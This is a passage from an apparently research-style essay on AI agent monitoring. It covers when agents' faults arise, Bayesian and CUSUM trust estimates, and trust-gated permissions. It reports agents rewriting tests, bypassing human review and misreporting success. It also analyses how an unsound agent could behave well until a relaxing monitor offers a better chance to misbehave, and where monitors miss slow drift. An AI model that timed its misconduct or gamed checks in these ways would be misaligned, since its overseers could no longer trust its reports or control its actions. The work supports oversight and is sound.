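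Jia and colleagues also looked for the first unsafe act in 170 failed runs. In 93 of them (55%), it came within the first two turns. Most of their experiments had a four-turn limit, however, and with that limit a constant risk per turn would also put slightly more than half of the failures in the first two turns. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, nine of ten failures came in the first two turns, compared with none of ten for the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview. But the two models' failures came from different kinds of scenario, so the gap may have little to do with the models.

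### Errors that carry forward

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, makes the most direct claim that an agent's risk of failure at each step rises as a run goes on. Nine models did synthetic tasks, such as updating account balances or applying a series of edits to a text, in more than 10,000 runs. In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

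But that average includes runs that had already gone wrong. In the text-editing task, one misapplied edit makes every later result wrong, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Suppose an agent that has made no errors so far has a 5% chance of making one at each step, and every step after an error counts as wrong. Average accuracy at step *t* is then 0.95ᵗ. In a 30-step run, that works out to 76% over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten, although the chance of a first error stays at 5% throughout.

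The timing of first errors is also consistent with a constant risk per step. Mittal reports that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run. In the invented example, where the risk is constant, runs that go wrong do so at step 12 on average, two-fifths of the way through. If risk rose steeply, first errors would usually come later than that.

Mistakes can also become more likely after an error, as in self-conditioning, where models copy the faults in their own history. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which GPT-4 eventually got 90.5% of its edits to work, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. In an average over all runs, a model that struggles after errors looks much like one that gets worse as runs get longer.

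Mittal's fourth task gives a better reason to suspect rising risk. The agent had to follow a chain of links, opening each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. If the risk per link were constant, its eight-link result would imply about 76% success with sixteen. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 27% of the time with sixteen links, also below the 45% implied by its eight-link result. Each measured success rate appears to be based on only about 15 runs. Zhao's objection applies here too, since a longer chain may be harder from the start.

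Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length, using the other three tasks. The normal version gave the agent one instruction per turn and kept the full history. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. When Mittal kept the same number of turns but shortened the history, each doubling cut the odds by about 50%. When all the instructions arrived in a single message, each doubling cut the odds by about 33%, statistically indistinguishable from the normal version.

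Mittal concludes that step count matters more than context length. The experiment shows that shortening the context doesn't solve the problem, but the shorter history also left out some earlier work that the agent may have needed. The effect of step count also reflects risk adding up over the episode, so it doesn't show that later operations are riskier than earlier ones.

These results are weak evidence of whether the billing agent will overstep its permissions. The commercial models tested were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all much less capable than the agents companies now use. The faults were wrong answers and unusable output, and an agent can get a balance wrong without overstepping its permissions.

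### Long sessions with newer agents

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a single session and also ran each task in a fresh session. They compared late tasks with fresh runs of the same tasks, which is fairer than comparing them with earlier tasks, because the later tasks might be harder.

On GAIA2, a set of personal-assistant tasks, there was no clear relationship between a task's position and the change in performance. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software issues, Muse Glimmer-30B solved fewer issues as the session went on. It solved 25.6% overall, compared with 45.8% in fresh sessions, and by the end it hardly ran any tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within one percentage point of their fresh-session scores. Performance can therefore decline over a session, but stronger models can largely avoid a drop in average success.

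Froger and colleagues measured task success, but some of the changes they saw would matter to a monitor. DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files 542 times in long sessions, compared with 56 in fresh ones. Some of those edits may have been reasonable, but an agent that rewrites tests to suit its own changes weakens a check on its work. On GAIA2, the agents also put in less effort from the second task onwards, using fewer turns and writing less.

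Misconduct spread through a session in one pilot run, which the team left out of its results. A configuration mistake let agents read the hidden history of the code, which contained the correct fixes. The agents found this out during the early tasks and were solving every issue by the third. Agents that started each task afresh never used the trick. Risk clearly rose within the session, but because the agents had discovered the fixes, so noticing the first copied fix would have given a monitor a much better warning than counting steps.

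### Real coding sessions

Data from ordinary use could show whether any of this happens without a simulated attacker or a planted temptation. Researchers who reviewed 8,600 real coding sessions found that about 2% included a severe case of an agent weakening or bypassing a check on its own work, and about the same share included an agent seriously misrepresenting its success. One agent removed a rule requiring human review, merged its code and then put the rule back.

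The published results break these rates down by behaviour and by model, but not by session length or position within a session. The AI judge that scored the sessions had to cite the passage where each fault occurred, so those citations could be used to compare earlier and later steps. The sessions should contain roughly 160 severe cases of each behaviour, which might be enough to reveal a strong trend. However, one user's sessions account for almost half of the severe cases of bypassed checks, possibly because that user had set unusually detailed review rules.

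Even if we knew where in an episode these faults occurred, late ones might reflect the order of the work, since code reviews usually come after the code and an agent can't bypass a review before there is one. A monitor would therefore do better to watch every commit and merge closely than to trust the agent steadily less as the episode goes on.

### The missing measurement

To settle the question, researchers would have to record the step at which each episode first went wrong or ended without a fault. For each step, they could then divide the number of first faults by the number of episodes that reached that step without a fault. Episodes that finish or stop safely should leave the count at that point, because they can no longer go wrong.

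A fault should be dated to the step where it began, which may be well before anyone notices it. In one of Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent wrote a script that collected contacts but stopped at 130 records, and later tasks reused the faulty script. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a suitable definition for safety faults: the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if the agent carried it out. Where a dataset has no reliable labels, GPT-5.1 suggests a label and two people review it. Runs whose first hazardous step remains unclear don't count towards the timing results.

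Bouke recommends also recording blocked attempts, because the chance of a harmful action is the chance that the agent tries it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the billing agent tries to reach the customer database no more often at step 150 than at step 5, but has learned how to get past the access controls, the company needs to fix the controls. If it tries more often, the company has a problem with the agent itself.

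A plain count by step could still mislead, because the longest episodes may be the ones where the agent is stuck. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. The company could control for this by saving the billing project at step 150 in many clean runs and letting two copies of each continue. One copy would keep the full history, and the other would start with a short note containing the same rules and the facts it needs. If the copies with the full history commit more first faults over the next 50 steps, something about a long history makes the agent riskier. A third copy, with harmless filler of the same length in place of the history, would help show whether length alone is responsible.

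If the risk among clean runs doubled from 0.1% per step in the first half of the 200-step job to 0.2% in the second, about 300 episodes would usually be enough to detect the increase.

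## What early good behaviour proves

Suppose the billing agent has reached step 100 and the monitor has seen nothing wrong. How much this proves depends on how an unsound agent, one prone to leave its task or exceed its limits, would have behaved over the same steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section assumes that an agent is either sound or unsound for the whole episode. Real agents can change partway through, and older evidence should then count for less.

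### The likelihood ratio of a clean step

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If the company puts the chance that its agent is unsound at 5%, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, sets out the rule for medical tests:

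new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. For a clean step,

likelihood ratio = chance of a clean step from an unsound agent / chance of a clean step from a sound agent.

Doctors use the same ratio for a negative test result. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, it runs from 0, when a negative result rules the disease out, to 1, when the result has no diagnostic value.

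Suppose an unsound agent shows a visible fault on 2% of the steps where it could, and a sound agent never does. (These rates are invented.) The likelihood ratio of a clean step is then 0.98. After 100 clean steps that all offered the chance,

new odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

so the chance that the agent is unsound has fallen from 5% to about 0.7%. Each clean step contributes very little to this. A negative result on the prostate cancer test that Habibzadeh uses as an example has a ratio of about 0.3, and it would take about 60 clean steps to match it.

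### Tested steps and elapsed steps

The record is much weaker evidence if few of the steps gave the agent an opportunity to go wrong. If only 10 of the 100 did, the chance that the agent is unsound is still 4.1%. The other 90 steps have a likelihood ratio of 1, because sound and unsound agents would both have behaved well on them. If an unsound agent would have behaved well on all 100, the chance stays at 5%. The monitor should therefore count only tested steps, meaning those on which an unsound agent might have done something wrong that the monitor would have noticed.

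A step can test for one fault without testing for another. For example, clean edits that the billing agent makes before it can connect to the live customer database don't count as tested steps for misuse of that database.

How much a clean record proves also depends on how many faults the monitor catches. Suppose an unsound agent commits a fault on 2.4% of the steps where it could. Anthropic's Claude Code monitor, which catches about 83% of unacceptable actions, would see a fault on about 2% of those steps, as in the example. A reviewer who catches only 5%, like Anthropic's paid testers late in their sessions, would see a fault on 0.12% of them. After 100 such steps with no fault seen, that reviewer should still put the chance that the agent is unsound at 4.5%.

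The company can add better tests of its own, such as leaving a dummy database password in a file that the agent has to read. If 30% of unsound agents would try the password, ignoring it is about as strong evidence of soundness as passing 18 ordinary tests. This works only if the agent can't recognise the trap, and recent models can often tell a staged scenario from real use.

### Similar steps are not independent tests

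Multiplying by 0.98 a hundred times assumes that each step is a separate test. If the billing agent knows how to replace the first of its 61 calls to the old library, it will probably replace the other 60 correctly, so the 61 clean edits are much closer to one test than to 61.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that allows for this. It has two parameters: *x*, the overall rate of faults, and *λ*, the chance that a fault on one step is followed by another on the next. The chance of *n* clean steps in a row is

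(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*x* / (1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

If *λ* equals *x*, a fault makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ, as in the first calculation. If *λ* is 1, the agent fails on either every step or none, and the formula reduces to 1 − *x*, so *n* clean steps provide only as much evidence as one. The table applies the model to the billing agent, with *x* set to 2% for an unsound agent.

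| Chance that one fault directly follows another (*λ*) | Independent tests that 100 clean steps are worth | Chance that the agent is unsound after 100 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 100 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 51 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 11 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 100% | 1 | 4.9% |

When *λ* is 90%, an unsound agent's faults come in bursts of about ten, separated by an average of 490 clean steps, so a 200-step episode could easily fall within one gap. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make claims about a system's reliability extremely optimistic.

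Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that in some circumstances a system that has never failed deserves less confidence than one that has failed a few times. An unreliable system would also have a perfect record if its failures were tightly bunched and the tests happened to miss them, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against bunching. These are worst-case results, since the method uses the most pessimistic starting beliefs that the assessor's evidence allows. They also concern software such as a nuclear plant's protection system, which may start each test afresh, while an agent carries its whole history from one step to the next. Xie argues that this carryover makes interactions with a language model a dependent sequence, so independence is even harder to assume.

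Nobody seems to have measured *λ* for agents. Until someone does, a company could group steps by kind and give full credit only to the first few clean steps in each group. The 61 library edits might then count as three or four tests, and the first change to the program's login code might count as a new test.

### Why clean episodes contain fewer unsound agents

The same arithmetic applies when the company runs the billing job many times. Suppose it starts 1,000 episodes, 50 of them with an unsound agent, and stops each one at its first visible fault. If every step is an independent test, the number of unsound agents still running gradually falls.

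| Tested steps completed | Unsound agents still running | Share of running episodes that are unsound | Risk of a visible fault on the next tested step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 41 | 4.1% | 0.08% |
| 50 | 18 | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.002% |

By step 100, the risk on the next step has fallen to about a seventh of its original level, although no agent has improved. Statisticians who study time to failure call an individual's hidden tendency to fail early its frailty. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes how frailty can mislead. Released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes. This could be because each of them is gradually reforming, or because there are two groups with constant risks, the reformed and the incorrigible, and the incorrigible go back to prison first. In one of the paper's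 examples, 80% of a group face a risk of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest a risk of 0.01. The group's overall risk starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, although nobody's own risk has changed.

This selection effect is the best statistical argument for trusting an agent more later in an episode. A monitor only needs to know how likely this clean episode is to go wrong next, not whether the agent has improved, and that likelihood is lower than it was early on. But the effect doesn't show that long histories make agents safer, so it would be a mistake to start new episodes with a long history already in the context. Vaupel and Yashin give a similar general warning about policies that depend on how individuals respond.

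Selection can also hide a rising risk. In another of their illustrations, half of a population has a high, constant risk, while the other half starts with a very low risk that climbs steadily. The overall risk falls at first, as the high-risk half drops out, and then rises. An observer who stopped early would see only the decline and might conclude that risk falls over time, even though no individual's risk ever fell. A company whose episodes usually end by step 100 could make the same mistake if it relied on that record when first letting its agent run to step 500.

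The argument also requires episodes to differ, even though copies of the same model run all of them. They can differ in what the agent has read, how it understood its instructions, or which approach it happened to choose first. If the problem is in the model itself, all 1,000 agents share it, so there is no sound group to outlast the others. Clean steps are then still evidence about the model, but the company should already have counted the evidence from its earlier episodes when it arrived at 5%.

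### Behaving well in order to be trusted

In the calculation, a clean record carries no weight if an unsound agent would have behaved well anyway. Economists have studied why people might do this. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The other person benefits from building a reputation by being useful, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarises work extending this idea to advisers, which found that an adviser whose interests conflict with the listener's will sometimes tell the truth to gain credibility and sometimes lie to exploit it.

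A monitor that relaxes over time can give an agent a reason to delay harmful actions. Suppose it blocks 90% of harmful actions at first but only 50% after 100 clean steps. An agent that wanted to upload the customer database would have a 10% chance of succeeding at step 5 and a 50% chance at step 105, so it would do better to wait. If the monitor checked database commands equally strictly throughout, the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

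A monitor that forgives honest mistakes makes it easier for a dishonest agent to avoid detection. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) studied insiders whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because honest insiders can also mislead people by accident, a dishonest one can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Similarly, an agent's deliberate faults could pass for honest mistakes if the monitor forgives each one separately.

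Selection doesn't remove agents that bide their time. Suppose that 10 of the 50 unsound agents in the earlier example are doing this and the other 40 are careless. After 100 tested steps, about five of the careless agents and all ten of the patient ones are still running, so the patient agents' share of the unsound group has risen from a fifth to two-thirds. The chance that a clean episode comes from an unsound agent has fallen to 1.6%, but it can't fall much below 1%, however long the record gets.

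Morris's model also suggests that supervision is useful even when it reveals little. An adviser with bad motives gives less biased advice while it has a reputation to protect, which Morris calls the discipline effect. This restraint disappears in the last round, when the adviser's reputation no longer matters. For the billing agent, the equivalent of the last round might be the final merge, or when it first gets the database password. However, an adviser with good motives may also withhold sincere advice that would look suspicious. Similarly, an agent that knows the monitor is scoring it could avoid a necessary but alarming command, or fail to report an honest mistake.

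A counterargument is that an agent needs a plan to behave well now and badly later, and planning may leave traces. The agent has to work out what the monitor checks, remember its aim over many steps and recognise the right moment to misbehave. Language models do much of their planning in writing, and that writing gave away Claude Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's tests and OpenAI's model when it evaded a scanner.

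The reply is strongest when the bad aim arises during the episode, for example from a planted instruction. The agent then has to carry the aim forward in its context, where a monitor might find it or compaction might delete it. The reply is weaker if training has given the model a standing tendency to behave only when it expects someone to be watching. Such a tendency needs no plan, just as a driver can slow down near speed cameras without planning to. Some monitors, such as Anthropic's, also don't receive the agent's prose, so they can't use the traces a plan leaves there, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may leave fewer traces.

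There is little evidence that current agents behave this way over a long episode. None of the four Claude models in the UK tests began sabotage unprompted, although a patient agent would also have passed that test. One in a hundred is therefore probably too high for an ordinary billing job. The argument is strongest for rare actions with severe consequences, which a monitor should never check less closely because of a long record of harmless edits.

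### How much more a fault should count

Bayes' rule already gives faults more weight than clean steps, because faults are rarer. How much more depends on how often a sound agent would commit the same fault. The table's rates for a tested step are invented, except for the 0.4% false-alarm rate, which comes from Anthropic's monitor.

| What the monitor sees | How often with an unsound agent | How often with a sound agent | Odds of unsoundness multiply by | Clean tested steps needed to cancel it |
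|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmed fault that sound agents rarely commit | 2% | 0.05% | 40 | about 190 |
| An alarm that nobody has investigated | 2.4% | 0.4% | 6 | about 90 |
| A confirmed fault that sound agents often commit | 2% | 1% | 2 | about 70 |

Suppose the agent commits the rare kind of fault straight after 100 clean steps. If every step was an independent test, the chance that it is unsound rises from 0.7% to about 23%. With only ten tested steps, it would be 63%, and with no record at all, 68%. A good record therefore counts in the agent's favour, but only if it consists of real tests. Even with 100 tested steps, the agent should still be checked, because at 23% the risk of another visible fault on the next tested step is about 0.5%, more than twice the level at which the company would pause it.

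A fault can also make later faults more likely. Salako and Zhao note that a first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and so lead to further failures, and inherited goal drift shows that agents can have a similar weakness. Good conduct offers no matching protection. Some agents in *BLINDSPOT* refused a forbidden request and later carried it out, so a clean step should raise the monitor's trust only slightly. A fault should lower that trust and also raise the risk the monitor expects from the agent's next steps, at least until someone has repaired the damage.

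The harm a fault might do doesn't justify giving it even more weight in the trust estimate. The company already accounts for that harm by pausing the agent when the risk reaches only 0.2%. If it also treated each fault as stronger evidence against the agent than it is, it would count the harm twice and pause reliable agents too often.

Language models don't weigh good and bad records in this way by themselves. If the agent never changes and its steps are independent, two faults and nine successes should produce the same estimate in any order. In Chen's escape games, order affected different models in opposite ways. When a partner failed twice after three good games, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 39% of its checks at that partner near the end of the run, compared with 55% when the two failures came first. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% at the partner when the failures came later and 82% when they came first, so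 a good start seems to have made the later failures look worse. Part of GPT-5.1's reaction may be sensible, because the failures after a good start were also more recent. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs, but a company that lets a language model judge an agent's record without a fixed rule could get a different level of trust just by changing the model.

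## How to recompute a trust estimate during an episode

The calculation for an unchanging agent needs one addition to cover an agent that leaves its task, or goes off course, partway through. Here, let *h* be the chance that an agent still on course goes off course during a step, which may happen many steps before any unacceptable action. Let *d* be the chance that an agent already off course shows a visible sign of it on a step. The trust estimate is one minus the chance that the agent is off course. Assume at first that an agent on course never shows a sign and that an agent off course never returns to its task.

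### The update after a clean step

Suppose that *h* is 0.1% and *d* is 2%. These values are illustrative, as are the other rates for the billing agent in this section unless a source is named. The company starts 100,000 billing episodes, and in 500 of them the agent is off course from the beginning, perhaps because it misread its instructions. During the first step, about 100 of the other 99,500 agents also go off course, which makes 600 off course and 99,400 on course. Twelve of the 600 show a visible sign, so 588 of the episodes with a clean first step are off course. For those episodes, the chance that the agent is off course has risen from 0.50% to 0.59%, even though the monitor saw nothing wrong.

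In general, after a clean step,

new odds of being off course = (old odds + *h*) × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *h*).

Adding *h* and dividing by 1 − *h* accounts for agents that leave the task during the step. Multiplying by 1 − *d* applies Bayes' rule, which increases trust after a clean step. If *h* is zero, only this multiplication remains, as in the calculation for an unchanging agent.

The formula is a special case of a standard method in change-point detection, the branch of statistics concerned with detecting when a stream of observations begins to behave differently. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the general version, which replaces 1 − *d* with the likelihood ratio of the monitor's latest observation. They credit the method to Shiryaev, who showed in the 1960s that when a change is equally likely at every step, no rule gives a better trade-off between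 false alarms and delay than raising an alarm once the probability that a change has happened passes a suitable threshold.

### Where the estimate settles

Each clean step pushes the odds up, because the agent may just have left its task, and down, because an agent off course might have shown a sign. The two effects cancel when the new odds equal the old ones. Writing *o* for the odds,

*o* × (1 − *h*) = (*o* + *h*) × (1 − *d*),

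which gives

settled odds = *h*(1 − *d*) / (*d* − *h*), if *d* is greater than *h*.

With the values above, that is 0.001 × 0.98 / 0.019, or about 0.052, so the chance that the agent is off course settles near 4.9%. When *h* and *d* are small, the settled chance is roughly *h* divided by *d*. The table shows how agents with different starting points approach this level.

| Clean steps completed | Chance off course, starting at 0.5% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
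|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 17.7% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

All three agents have perfect records, but the monitor should trust the first one less as the episode goes on and the last one more. Trust should fall with length for an agent that starts above the settled level, and a clean record should raise it for one that starts below, so both views can be right.

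The estimates in the middle column depend heavily on *h*. For an agent that doesn't change, 100 clean steps cut the chance of unsoundness from 5% to 0.7%. But if the agent has a one in a thousand chance of going off course at each step, the estimate is still close to 5% after the same 100 clean steps.

The level also depends on the monitor. If *d* drops to 0.5%, the chance of being off course settles near 20%, although the agent is no worse than before. Such a drop could happen during an episode if, for instance, the record became too long for the monitor to read well. If *d* fell at step 100, when the estimate was near 4.9%, the estimate would climb slowly, reaching about 10% by step 200.

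If *d* is no greater than *h*, the estimated chance that the agent is off course keeps rising towards certainty. If the monitor can't detect any faults, an estimate that starts at 0.5% would reach 18.5% after 200 clean steps. Trust should also fall slightly when the agent spends 30 steps on work that could send it off course but couldn't reveal a fault, however clean those steps look.

Nobody has good values for *h*, which is the weak point of this method. *SafetyDrift* (2026) comes closest. It models an agent as moving between states of increasing risk until it reaches a violation, from which it can't return. For each category of task, the system calculates in advance how likely each state is to lead to a violation. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. That would be enough warning to pause an agent, but the false positives would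 be hard to tolerate in everyday coding.

Agents can also return to their task on their own, as the models in the Assistant Axis paper did when the subject changed. This possibility would lower the settled level. An agent that deliberately waits to act would raise it, because its *d* is close to zero until it acts.

### After a suspicious step

Real monitors also raise alarms about agents that are on course. At the rates used earlier for uninvestigated alarms, the chance of an alarm at each step is 2.4% for an agent off course and 0.4% for one on course. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the agent is off course by 6. A clean step multiplies them by 0.976/0.996, which is still about 0.98, so the settled level hardly changes.

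If an alarm comes when the chance of being off course is 4.9%, the chance rises to 24%. After 36 clean steps it is still about 16%, and after 100 it is 8%. The alarm's effect on the odds halves every 36 steps. Evidence that the agent is on course fades at the same rate, because an agent that was on course at step 10 may have gone off course since. *h* and the monitor's error rates determine this rate. With a weaker monitor (*d* = 0.5%), the halving would take about 173 steps.

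### Three simpler records

Many systems avoid estimating *h* and *d* by keeping a simpler record. The commonest is a Beta average, named after the probability distribution behind it. From a uniform prior, in which every rate of good conduct is equally likely at the start,

trust = (clean steps + 1) / (all steps + 2).

After 95 clean steps and 5 suspicious ones, trust is 96/102, or 0.94.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts a well-known version of this method, the beta reputation system of Jøsang and Ismail, to language models that negotiate with one another. A model only counts good and bad events in the transcript, and ordinary code computes the trust score. This helps with the inconsistency in Chen's escape games, where models weighed the same failures differently depending on their order. The system also multiplies the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding each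 new observation. With a factor of 0.9, the same 95 clean and 5 suspicious steps give a trust score of 0.58.

A third kind of record is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. In a simple version,

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + step score − allowance).

If a suspicious step scores 1, a clean step scores 0 and the allowance is 0.5, the CUSUM score stays at zero through the 95 clean steps, then rises by 0.5 with each of the five suspicious steps to reach 2.5. The result would be the same after 950 clean steps or none, because the score can't go below zero, so earlier clean steps can't offset later suspicious ones.

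The next table shows the result at step 100 when the same five suspicious steps occur at different points in the episode. The last row applies the update formula to an agent that began with a 0.5% chance of being off course, treating each suspicious step as an uninvestigated alarm.

| Method | 95 clean, then 5 suspicious | 5 suspicious, then 95 clean | Every 20th step suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
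| Beta average (trust) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Beta average with forgetting factor 0.9 (trust) | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| CUSUM (suspicion) | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Update formula (chance of being on course) | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The plain Beta average ignores order, so it can't distinguish an agent that has just gone wrong from one that recovered long ago. It also estimates how often the agent's steps look clean, while a monitor needs to know how likely the agent is to be on course. An agent off course may look clean on 98% of its steps, so a high average, such as 0.94, is compatible with very low trust.

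A long record also lets an agent misbehave repeatedly without falling below a fixed threshold. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's reports can be false while its Beta reputation stays at or above its starting value. With a uniform prior, the limit is almost half. If each false report counts three times as much as a valid one, the limit falls to a quarter. If the penalty grows with every false report, any steady rate of false reports eventually pushes the reputation below its starting value.

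The forgetting factor makes trust respond to recent trouble, but it discards most of the record. With a factor of 0.9, all past steps together never count for more than ten, so trust can't exceed 0.92 however long the agent behaves well, and a company that required 0.95 would never let it proceed. A factor of 0.99 raises the ceiling to 0.99, but then the five late suspicious steps lower trust only to 0.91. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) combines forgetting with a heavier penalty for failures. When failures count three times as much as successes, trust settles at 0.75 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.13 for one that succeeds 30% of the time. The forgetting factor affects only how quickly trust reaches these levels.

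CUSUM reacts quickly to a cluster of bad steps but misses the same number spread out. With an allowance of 0.5, an agent could do something suspicious on every second step without its score ever passing 0.5. A smaller allowance would catch this but would also let false alarms accumulate. The better version of CUSUM scores each step by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A threshold of 6.9 then gives an average of at least 1,000 steps between false crossings, according to a bound that Halme and Koivunen cite. With the rates above, each alarm adds 1.8 to the score and each clean step subtracts 0.02, so four alarms close together would cross the threshold.

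In the table, five alarms in 100 steps lower the trust estimate sharply because only about 0.4 false alarms would be expected. But the update formula treats the alarms as independent. If the monitor has wrongly flagged the same harmless script five times in a row, the five alarms are little more evidence than one, and the chance that the agent is on course would be about 0.79 instead of 0.003. The company would learn more by examining the script than by refining the calculation.

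Where independence is a fair assumption, the choice between the Bayesian update formula and CUSUM depends partly on when agents tend to go wrong. Halme and Koivunen compared them in a simulation, with thresholds set so that each raised a false alarm about once in 1,000 observations. Both took longest to detect a change that came at the first observation. CUSUM was faster in that case, and the Bayesian method was faster when the change came later.

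### Monitors that accumulate evidence

The Role-Goal-Evidence monitor built by He and colleagues works much like CUSUM with a forgetting factor. After each step, a language model fills in a structured form, recording for example whether the step fits the agent's role and whether evidence supports it. Fixed arithmetic turns the answers into a deviation score, which is zero when the run matches its task. The monitor then updates a running total:

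new total = 0.85 × old total + deviation score.

The monitor raises an alarm if the total passes 0.65, and other rules respond to a single very bad step or a run of worsening ones. A steady deviation of 0.15 per step would cross that threshold on the seventh step, but a steady 0.09 would never cross it, because the total levels off at 0.6. The deviation score can't be negative, so a long period of perfect conduct does not offset later deviations.

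The researchers tested the monitor on 248 short runs, of which 81 departed from their task at a known point. With either GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, the monitor detected these departures with an F1 score above 93% on all three benchmarks. F1 combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct. At least 95.8% of harmless runs passed without an alarm.

On another 87 runs, which only looked consistent with the task, the median F1 was 18.2%, and results ranged from 0% to 98.4%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen shows whether the job is finished. The billing job falls somewhere in between, because a monitor can see that the tests pass and that no calls to the old library remain, but no outside signal shows whether the agent has checked enough of the program.

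The longest run in the collection had 18 steps. If false alarms were equally likely at every step, a monitor with the worst published rate would flag about two-thirds of harmless 200-step runs. Before using such a monitor on the billing agent, the company would have to raise the monitor's thresholds or make its alarms easy to dismiss.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM on 2,823 agent episodes. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of the next step, such as the content of the agent's text, how certain the model is of its words and which action it takes. CUSUM then adds up the prediction errors. The calculation takes about 200 microseconds per step and needs no second language model.

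Dubey compared this with a simpler method that ignores earlier steps. In 1,002 episodes with planted failures, the advantage of accumulating evidence depended on how much of the run remained after the failure began.

| Steps after the failure began | Extra failures detected by accumulating evidence |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

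This favours CUSUM for a 200-step job, provided the damage isn't done in the first few steps after the run goes wrong. It may often happen that quickly, since 61% of the 771 failed runs in an outside collection ended within three steps of going wrong.

After calibration on one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, the monitor did no better than chance on another, Llama 3.1 8B, and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised its score to 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A company that changes its agent's model should therefore assume the old thresholds no longer work.

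Every monitor of this kind that Dubey tested missed slow goal drift, because accumulating evidence can't help when each step follows predictably from the one before. The monitors did detect 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of five collections. A monitor that compares the run with its task is more likely to catch slow drift. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged episodes from one collection, it caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases in which something had corrupted the agent's context. The CUSUM monitor caught every case of corrupted context.

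Plain checks of the work beat the statistical monitor in a direct comparison. Recomputing the agent's totals from its tool results caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised this to 96%, with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. For the billing agent, running the full test suite every 20 steps would probably improve the trust estimate more than a better way of averaging alarms. Such a check raises *d*, which lowers the level at which doubt settles.

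### Systems that turn trust into authority

A low trust estimate only has an effect once the system changes what the agent may do. In SAFEFLOW, Li and colleagues give each part of an agent system a level that determines which information it can see and act on. An agent's last 100 operations are scored by the mean of a Beta distribution that starts from a uniform prior. The agent can move to a better level if this score exceeds a suggested threshold of 0.98 and a separate, more trusted model approves. A violation lowers the agent's level immediately, so it can no longer read the kind of information it mishandled.

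If every operation counted as 1, an agent would need 49 clean operations in a row to pass 0.98. With a full window of 100, a single violation leaves the average at 100/102, still just above the threshold. But SAFEFLOW gives more weight to operations that involve sensitive information. If routine edits counted as only 0.1 each, 100 clean ones would bring the average to 0.92, too low for promotion. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from earning database access by editing text files. The fixed window is cruder, since a violation counts in full until 100 more operations have passed and then disappears. The main published results are for SAFEFLOW as a whole, so they don't show how much the trust score contributes.

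The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, from Shihab and colleagues, combines trust, stability and risk into a readiness score and uses it to sort agents into six levels of authority. An agent moves up one level only after its readiness exceeds the top of its current level by a margin for three observations in a row. If readiness falls by more than 0.10 between consecutive observations, the policy immediately cuts the agent's authority to the level the new score supports.

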